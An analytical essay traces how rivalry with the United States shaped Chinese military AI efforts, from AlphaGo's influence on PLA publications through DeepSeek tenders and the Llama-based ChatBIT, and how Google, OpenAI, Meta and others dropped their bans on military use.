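The best evidence that AlphaGo made a difference comes from Wenquan Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a dissertation that draws on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. It found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI. To estimate this effect, it used the synthetic control method, which combines several comparison series into one that closely follows the real series until AlphaGo's release, then treats any later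 gap between the two as the effect.

The dissertation also reports that Chinese military researchers connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. Patell and Guest cite this finding to show that a rival may see close links between a government and a company even where few exist. DeepMind was in Britain and had built a program to play a game, but PLA researchers treated the result as a military signal, regardless of whether DeepMind or the US government had any military purpose.

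Rivalry with the United States probably shaped how the PLA interpreted AlphaGo's victory. Since 2014 the Pentagon had been pursuing the Third Offset, a strategy to restore its military lead with AI, robotics and related technologies. PLA researchers followed it closely and feared a new "generational gap" between the two armed forces. Officers already worried about the Pentagon's plans had good reason to see AlphaGo as proof that those plans might work. This also complicates the statistical result, because the synthetic control method can't easily separate AlphaGo's effect from that of other events that drew the PLA's attention to AI at about the same time. The increase in articles also doesn't show that the military adopted more AI.

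### China's 2017 plan and the "Sputnik moment"

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

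Most of the plan concerns civilian life, from farming and courts to care for the elderly. The part on military-civil fusion is a single paragraph in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It calls for regular coordination among universities, companies, research institutes and the military industry, and for technology to move both ways between civilian and military use. AI is to support command and decision-making, defense equipment and "military deduction", a term that Kania takes to cover planning, wargaming and simulation. PLA writers had cited AlphaGo in connection with command and wargaming. The paragraph contains no budget or deadline, but two of the agencies responsible for carrying out the plan answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

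The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and sought a first-mover advantage for China, but it also promised to deepen international cooperation on AI rules. CNAS (2019), a think tank in Washington, notes that the plan does not mention arms races. In September 2018 a Chinese government think tank urged Beijing to avoid one. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately told a meeting that he supported something like arms control for military robotics and AI in cybersecurity, but he thought it would be uniquely difficult, partly because AI is cheap and spreads easily.

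In his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the match against Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science and space. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI lend this some support. According to Quartz, they told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the ambitions of the 2017 plan.

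But the planning appears to have begun before Ke Jie's defeat. In March 2017, the government established a national deep learning laboratory led by Baidu, the Chinese search company. That spring, the premier put AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. The match ended on May 27. By May 29, Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* was quoting a New York Times report that China was already preparing a multibillion-dollar AI program.

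Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 is a more plausible turning point, but some of the planning was older too. In May 2015 the government made robotics and intelligent manufacturing part of its industrial strategy, and that year Baidu's chief executive began to campaign for a national "China Brain" project. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, but according to CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, officials wrote it to carry out a State Council document from 2015. The match may still have affected the plan's wording or urgency.

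Chinese scientists had other arguments for a national effort. The computer scientist Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, called AlphaGo a notable breakthrough but put more weight on the spread of sensors and data, and on demand from cities, hospitals and factories. The government later named one of its research megaprojects "AI 2.0". Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

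Research output shows no sudden change either. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) found "remarkably stable exponential growth" in AI publications in both countries. This doesn't contradict Wenquan Xiao's finding, because military papers could increase sharply without much effect on the national total. Together, the two studies suggest that AlphaGo had more effect on what the PLA paid attention to than on the overall development of Chinese AI.

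South Korea also reacted strongly to AlphaGo, though it is an American ally and had no reason to fear an American attack. Within days of the defeat of Lee Sedol, who is South Korean, its government announced a fund of about $860 million for AI research. Some of China's civilian investment may have had the same motives as South Korea's, such as national pride and the fear of missing an economic opportunity. The PLA's interest in AI for command is harder to explain without military rivalry with the United States.

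Project Maven began three months before the July plan, so the plan can't have prompted it, though some observers in Washington read the plan as the start of a new technological competition.

### Project Maven and the protest at Google

American drones were recording far more video than intelligence analysts could watch. Maven's engineers trained computer vision software on labeled footage to pick out objects such as people, vehicles and buildings. The software marked these objects on the screen, and analysts decided what they meant. The resulting intelligence could be used to plan a strike, though the software itself did not fire weapons.

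Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven in a memo on April 26, 2017. Work worried about China's military use of AI, and he argued in the memo that the Pentagon needed the technology to keep its advantage over increasingly capable competitors. But the first task he set was to process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. Concern about China helps explain why senior officials wanted to adopt AI in general, but the war and the backlog of video better explain why they began with this system.

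By December 2017, about eight months after the memo, analysts were using Project Maven's first algorithms in the campaign against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said that it was paid for through "rapid acquisition authorities", which shortened contracting. Image recognition had also improved rapidly since 2012, mostly through civilian research, so Maven's engineers could concentrate on adapting it to military footage. The urgency of the war and the maturity of the software helped the Pentagon move quickly, and neither depended on China.

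Kania warned in November 2017 that some technology companies might refuse to work with the Pentagon and that relations between Washington and Silicon Valley could become contentious, both of which soon happened. She thought military-civil fusion might give the PLA an advantage in working with companies, although Chinese companies would not always be eager to help either.

Google had not announced its part in Maven. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon use TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building AI models, to recognize objects in drone footage. Google replied that the software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Many employees still objected, because people could use the results to choose targets. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel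 the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

On June 1, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The principles also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, and uses that went against international law and human rights. Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. These rules would not clearly have excluded Maven, since analyzing video is not the same as building a weapon. In October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be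 sure the work would fit the principles. Google kept the ban on AI for weapons until 2025.

### The dispute over Google's Beijing center

Google's critics pointed out that it had opened an AI research center in Beijing in December 2017, months before it withdrew from Maven. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then America's most senior military officer, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump wrote that Google was helping China's military but not America's.

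Google answered that it was not working with the Chinese military but was working with the US government, including the Pentagon, on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Trump softened his position later that month after meeting Pichai. In July his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said he and the president knew of no Google work with the Chinese government that raised concerns.

Dunford's charge of indirect help was more plausible than Trump's. People trained at a Google laboratory could later work for a company or university that served the PLA. Kania lists many similar links between foreign companies and Chinese institutions, including a laboratory that Microsoft established in 2004 with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university closely tied to military research. But such links don't show that a transfer took place, and neither Dunford nor Trump publicly identified a military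 system that had come out of the Beijing center.

Closing the center would also have left China with other ways to learn from Google's work. Anyone there could download TensorFlow, and the PLA had learned from AlphaGo by watching a public match and reading about it. The accusation did make refusing military work politically riskier for American companies. They could no longer treat the decision as a matter between themselves and their employees, because politicians could present it as a choice between the United States and China.

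### Maven after Google

The Pentagon kept up its wider AI effort when Google left. In June 2018, the month of Google's announcement, it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces. Other companies took over the work on Maven, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its best-known supplier. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which shows commanders data from many sources on one screen.

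Google's departure may have slowed the project and deprived it of some expertise, but no one can know how fast Maven would have grown if Google had stayed. The Pentagon still wanted the technology, and it could replace Google because several other companies could supply good image recognition by 2018 and wanted the business. A refusal would matter more if the company had a large technical lead or if its competitors refused too. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, the kind of use that the protesters at Google had feared.

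## What the Chinese military buys from civilian AI suppliers, 2023 to 2026

In 2017 Kania thought military-civil fusion might make it easier for the PLA than for the Pentagon to work with technology companies. The PLA's purchasing notices from 2023 and 2024 partly test this idea. By then hundreds of civilian companies and universities were selling AI to the PLA, mostly under small contracts, while state-owned firms earned most of the money. The notices contain much less evidence about whether the products worked.

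### Who won the PLA's AI contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, used 343 contracts. The two studies covered different periods, so the difference in their counts doesn't measure growth.

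The researchers searched the notices for Chinese keywords and used a language model to classify each one. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The researchers counted anything that might involve developing or using AI, apart from medical systems, so the total includes drones, virtual-reality training systems, data labeling and specialized chips.

Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more and classified them by what they disclosed on their websites and in business registers. Companies that reported state ownership counted as state-owned enterprises, and universities and independent institutes counted as research institutions. All other companies counted as nontraditional vendors, so the label means only that a company did not report state ownership. The researchers think many of these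 vendors almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, shows how close those ties can be. A former designer at a state-owned aircraft company founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is one of the first companies outside the state-owned sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system.

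Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the 338 organizations, yet the state-owned firms were still ahead on most other measures:

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

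The typical nontraditional vendor won about three contracts, while the typical state-owned enterprise won about ten, each worth more than four times as much as a nontraditional vendor's contract. State-owned enterprises therefore received 63 percent of the disclosed contract value. Research institutes inside these enterprises won $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors combined. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a military electronics conglomerate, won 90 contracts. The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital won 20, the most of any nontraditional vendor.

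McFaul and colleagues' counting method widens the contrast because it credits a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. A conglomerate with dozens of institutes counts once, and so does a small software company. This is a reasonable way to find out who controls the suppliers, but it makes the share of organizations a poor guide to who does the work. The policy analyst Charles Sun writes that private firms are "doing most of the delivering" in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), which QOSHE reposted from The Diplomat. But nontraditional vendors among the 338 had just under half of the contracts and about a quarter of the disclosed value.

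### How well military-civil fusion works

The policy was meant to bring competition into an inefficient industry, and this market does seem to have some. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. However, the notices list only the three strongest bids, so these figures leave out many failed bids. State-owned enterprises also remain shielded from competition for major weapons, which account for most of the spending.

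McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the change. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was encouraging private companies to enter defense work. But China's technology sector was also growing rapidly then, and many of these companies would probably have existed anyway. They also have commercial reasons to bid, since military contracts can bring higher margins than civilian sales and registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation.

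Many of these suppliers' products need little change for military use. The drone maker JOUAV, which has sold to customers in 40 countries, won 12 contracts. A civilian crew on a fishing boat could use its drones and thermal sensors to spot ships at night, far beyond the horizon (Defense One, 2025).

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, slightly more than the ceiling of the US Army's 2024 contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System. The comparison is rough because the Chinese total excludes secret contracts and the Army may spend less than the ceiling.

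The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (the study gives 16). Their value rose by 12.5 percent. Wallace associated an arms race with growth of 10 percent a year in a country's whole military budget. The value of these awards grew faster than that, but they are a small part of China's military budget.

### Civilian universities

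In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", in which AI directs weapons in a naval battle and adjusts as conditions change. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which reproduces the start of a Wall Street Journal report. Choosing a contractor normally takes longer than six days, so the PLA was probably interested before the study appeared, which makes this a weak example of an army discovering civilian research and adopting it quickly.

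McFaul and colleagues count 15 contracts for Shanghai Jiao Tong over the two years and seven for Tsinghua University. Some universities with few known military links also won contracts. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated a low risk for defense ties, won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

The Journal's report, as it appears on Magzter, concludes that the PLA has drawn on universities and companies more systematically than the US military has. The CSET data alone can't establish this because they include no American contracts.

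### What the PLA asked for

Award notices identify the winners but often describe the product only briefly. Requests for proposals, in which the buyer sets out its needs, are more detailed. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They did not count the requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their findings describe themes but not the share of requests in each.

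Some PLA units wanted AI to recognize submarines from sonar data and to map the ocean's noise, temperature and salt content, which affect how sonar works. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. Other units wanted to predict satellites' orbits or interfere with their signals. One request described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

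The PLA also asked for decision-support systems, which combine data from many sources to help commanders understand a situation and decide what to do. Some would predict unrest or political crises from news and social media. Another request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which operators could use to produce fake scenes.

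Much of what the PLA asked for had little to do with the United States. Units wanted face recognition and license-plate readers for their base gates. Some wanted to search phones, possibly their own soldiers', for signs of gambling, and one asked for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Another wanted a language model to spot early signs of an epidemic.

Many requests gave the contractor only three to six months to deliver. Most budgets were small, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was often trying out prototypes and did not expect all of them to succeed.

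An employee of a leading Chinese technology company described a slower process, with long procurement cycles and strict cost control that make it hard to pay for long-term research, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of an August 2026 South China Morning Post story. Both accounts can be right, because the deadline in a request is counted from the signing of the contract, which may follow months of approvals. A prototype is also much quicker to build than a system like Maven, which the employee's company hoped to match.

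Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest companies. An established contractor can still offer a product built on a younger laboratory's newest open-weight model.

### How DeepSeek entered PLA tenders

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. PLA units and their contractors could then get a capable Chinese model almost immediately and run it on a closed network, without DeepSeek's permission or dependence on a foreign company.

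In an October 2024 notice, the PLA had already asked for GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. The notice appears in an investigation by two US House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

DeepSeek's models appeared in tenders soon after R1 came out. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province requested a training range for cyber operations that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". In August another unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other requests involved controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and producing propaganda.

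Estimates of the number of DeepSeek tenders vary. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that it had seen a dozen such tenders, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify all of those in the Jamestown study. Sun refers to hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but may have confused them with the several hundred tenders that Cheung told Reuters he had analyzed. Even hundreds would be a tiny share of the notices on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 a day.

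PLA researchers liked DeepSeek partly because it needed less computing power. They argued that it could run on less advanced Chinese chips and close to the battlefield, where jamming may cut the connection to a data center. They also liked that the model was under Chinese control. Contractors advertised Huawei chips partly for the same reason, and partly because of American chip controls.

The technology still depended partly on the United States. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for work with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The DeepSeek model it named was probably one built on Meta's Llama. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence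 systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

A tender that names a model is weak evidence that its developer agreed to help the military, because a contractor could install DeepSeek or Qwen without the developer knowing. Some developers may still have helped, as the US government claims. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. In 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it regards as supporting the PLA, Asia Times reported.

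### Why a tender does not show a working capability

Tenders and contract awards show what a military unit wants and what a company has promised, but not whether the product arrived, passed its tests or came into routine use. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. The House committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

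Public demonstrations are only slightly better evidence. In February 2025 the state-owned weapons maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, so Norinco had probably designed most of the vehicle before then. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed of the assessments does not show whether they were good.

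Some of the doubts come from inside the PLA. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at its artillery and air defense academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field. They found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defense institutes complained of uneven response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. Even institutions that favored DeepSeek wanted it to pass military testing first, and open weights did little to shorten that testing.

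The PLA's routine use of AI may begin with mundane work. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and several of the PLA's requests are for similar help. The Pentagon publishes the number of people who use GenAI.mil, but no comparable figure is available for the PLA.

### The penalty on 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, according to Cheung and Lau. It is a private company with 266 employees in a coal-mining region of northern China. It sells computing hardware based on Huawei chips and is eligible for classified projects.

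On February 8, 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted false materials in a bid. The department banned the company from all military procurement for a year and extended the penalty to its legal representative and bidding agent. Sun does not identify the contract, so the case doesn't prove that the DeepSeek system failed. But it is a reason to distrust contractors' claims about themselves, which are the source of much of the public evidence on Chinese military AI.

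Other suppliers have broken the rules too. Researchers at Natto Thoughts, a threat intelligence group, counted at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026, none of them for a faulty product, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. The cybersecurity company Beijing TopSec received a lifetime ban in January 2026 after an investigation into collusion. Natto Thoughts sees the penalties as an attempt to make purchasing more professional, and notes that the PLA still depends heavily on these companies. A rise in penalties could mean stricter enforcement, more cheating or both.

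### What public notices leave out

Public notices exclude classified purchases and probably overrepresent newcomers. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry. It can approach its established suppliers privately, through invitation-only or single-source contracts. State-owned enterprises therefore probably receive a larger share of all PLA spending on AI than of the published awards.

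Even the public record has gaps. More than a quarter of the award notices list no price, and McFaul and colleagues did not classify the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract. Probasco and colleagues studied requests that are no longer online and did not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation. Notices also seldom include a unit's reason for wanting a product, which makes it harder to tell the PLA's motives apart.

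### Why the PLA bought more AI

The PLA's purchases are the clearest sign that it fears the United States. A military worried mainly about a weaker neighbor would have less need to find quiet submarines or disrupt an advanced satellite network. But the PLA's requests for base security and phone monitoring can be explained without that fear. Rivalry with the United States therefore explains some of the most dangerous items on the list better than it explains the list as a whole.

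Xi's modernization targets create their own demand for AI. In 2017 he called for the PLA to be largely modern by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century, and he has since urged it to adopt AI faster. Table.Media's *AI arms race* (2026) predicts that China's new Five-Year Plan will increase the pace again. Chinese leaders set these targets partly because they want to match and surpass the US military, but the targets give officers a reason to start AI projects even when relations with Washington improve.

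The distrust of officers and lack of combat experience that Kania described in 2017 still matter. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, China's leaders hope AI will make up for both and keep commanders from being overwhelmed in a fast war. That hope conflicts with the PLA's public position that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks this position may not last. An army with these worries would want decision-support software against any serious opponent.

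The effect of the anti-corruption campaign is harder to judge. It has removed more than 100 senior officers, many of them over corruption in procurement. Sun argues that this helped private companies that could deliver quickly, because it broke up the relationships established suppliers relied on. New competitive bidding rules issued in 2024 may also have helped them. But the purge also removed officials who knew how to approve and manage contracts, which could cause delays for all suppliers. Sun does not compare private companies' share of contracts before and after the purge, so the argument is a plausible guess.

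The arrival of good domestic models best explains the timing of the DeepSeek tenders. The PLA already feared the United States in 2023, when it could not yet buy a Chinese model as capable as R1. It began requesting DeepSeek within about two months of R1's release. Chinese police forces and companies adopted DeepSeek in the same year, although they were not preparing for war with the United States. Military suppliers also adapt whatever is popular in the civilian market. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, reports that DataExa, whose other customers include China's central bank and China Mobile, launched a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw in March 2026.

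Rivalry with the US may still have made the PLA more eager to buy civilian AI, especially models that no American company could withdraw. Without the rivalry, the PLA would probably still have wanted DeepSeek for translating and drafting documents, but it would have had less reason to seek AI that could find American submarines.

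## Llama in Chinese military research and the end of company limits, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to the PLA had turned Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Three days later, Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and contractors. By the following July, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and four leading AI companies had accepted Pentagon contracts. Several of the companies gave rivalry with China as a reason, though OpenAI had relaxed its rules almost ten months before the Reuters report.

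| Date | Event | Rivalry in the company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | None |
| October 24, 2024 | OpenAI sets out its approach to national security | Democracies should lead in AI |
| November 1, 2024 | Reuters reports on ChatBIT | Not applicable |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defense | China is racing to build open models |
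| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril announce work on drone defense | The US and China are in a race |
| February 4, 2025 | Google removes its pledge on weapons | Democracies should lead a global competition |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI announces a Pentagon contract | None |
| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces awards to four companies | Anthropic warns of authoritarian misuse |

### OpenAI's change of policy

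After the protests over Project Maven, many AI developers prohibited military uses of their models, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. OpenAI's policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the version of January 10, 2024, OpenAI still told customers not to harm people or "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military, The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

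A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and the freedom to pursue some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The spokesperson said in a statement, which Verdict also quoted, that the old wording had left it unclear whether the company could do such work. Neither explanation mentioned China.

Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy emphasized compliance with the law, which permits much of warfare. The Intercept found custom ChatGPT bots that military personnel appeared to be using for paperwork despite the old ban. OpenAI had a close commercial link to the Pentagon through Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools.

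### What ChatBIT was

The ChatBIT paper had six authors, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that they wanted a tool to gather and process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. They built it from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Reuters called the model Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. The model was therefore about 20 months old when the story appeared, and Meta had since released much stronger ones.

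The researchers fine-tuned the model by training it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, which served as examples of the work they wanted it to do. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites their paper in describing a low-cost method called low-rank adaptation. Engineers leave the original weights unchanged and train two thin matrices, whose product they add to the weights. If a layer has 5,000 × 5,000 weights, which is 25 million, a 5,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 5,000 matrix together contain only 80,000 numbers to train. A military institute can pay for this even if it could never train a model like Llama from scratch.

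Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training, and the PLA's researchers got the benefit of that training for free. But such a small dataset does limit how much the model could learn about war.

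The paper's claims about performance were modest too. Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* that ChatBIT allegedly reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. Cheung explains that this figure was for Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, which ChatBIT beat on two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. These mostly count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, so a high score does not establish that the answer is true or useful to a commander. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

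ChatBIT's developers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Cheung concludes that adaptations of Llama are already improving China's defenses, but most of the military work he describes is experimental. In the experiment closest to combat, researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Their system's scores rose by 25 to 31 percent, but only in a simulation.

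### Meta's exception for American defense

Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". The ban probably restrained American contractors more than the PLA, because a Chinese military institute that had downloaded the weights risked almost nothing by ignoring it, while a contractor risked a dispute with Meta.

On November 4, Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. The exception reportedly also covered agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (AIhub, 2024). Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) and named 14 partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

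Clegg argued mainly that one open standard for AI models would spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, and that it should be American. He wrote that China and other competitors were "investing heavily to leap ahead of the U.S." but did not mention ChatBIT.

Meta was already courting the US government before the Reuters report. On October 30, two days before the report, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company was working to get Llama adopted "across the US government". He also said that Meta would benefit commercially if Llama became the industry standard, because improvements would flow back into its products. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI tools, and the three days between the report and Meta's announcement were very little time to line up 14 partners. Reuters had asked Meta for comment,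 so the company probably knew that the story was coming, and this may have affected the date or wording of the announcement.

### Whether open release helps both sides equally

Critics of open release argue that a company gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights. Cheung calls bans written into licenses "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise pointed out in 2025 that users can modify a released model for purposes its developer prohibits. William Hannas of CSET doubted that anything could keep China out of the "cookie jar", because China's best scientists work so closely with America's. If he is right, keeping Llama's weights private would have done less to slow the PLA than Cheung hopes.

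Many American companies still favor open release. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, argues that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership. It favors targeted legal measures over sweeping restrictions. Some of these companies sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open models, so they have a financial interest in open release.

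The Chinese and American militaries can download the same open model, but they don't benefit from it equally. An open model helps most when an army has nothing else as good. In 2023 that probably described the PLA, since the Pentagon could also use closed American models. Open release can therefore narrow the gap in models, but the benefit to each army also depends on its data, engineers and computing power, and on whether it can test the resulting system properly.

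Restricting American open models also became less useful in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and gave the PLA a capable Chinese alternative. Keeping a model closed offers only partial protection, because Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of closed American models.

### OpenAI and Google appeal to democracy

OpenAI began to describe its work in terms of rivalry after it changed its policy. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "democratic AI" to prevail over "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. On October 24 the Biden administration released a memorandum encouraging agencies to use AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". Its examples of suitable work included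 logistics, translation and reducing harm to civilians.

In December OpenAI moved closer to combat by partnering with Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems. Their models would help air-defense crews detect, assess and respond to drones. *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024), the press release, cited the "accelerating race between the United States and China" and the danger that drones pose to troops as reasons for the partnership. The arrangement came close to what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had described that January, when she told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording might let it support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons directly.

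Google changed its AI principles on February 4, 2025, deleting a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had included weapons, according to Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. In Google's *Responsible AI*, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI had written almost the same thing in October. Manyika and Hassabis did not name China or mention the deleted pledge.

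Manyika and Hassabis also argued that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones and that governments had since published common standards for it. These are reasonable grounds for revising principles from 2018, but they don't explain why Google had to drop its promise about weapons. Google said it would instead follow widely accepted principles of international law and assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed the risks.

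### The July 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of military work (CDAO, 2025). The office's head, Doug Matty, said that adopting AI helped to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries", but did not name the adversaries.

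Anthropic gave a similar reason for its two-year agreement, writing that democracies needed technological leadership "to protect against authoritarian misuse". Its Claude models were already running on classified networks through Palantir. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over two safeguards that the company wanted.

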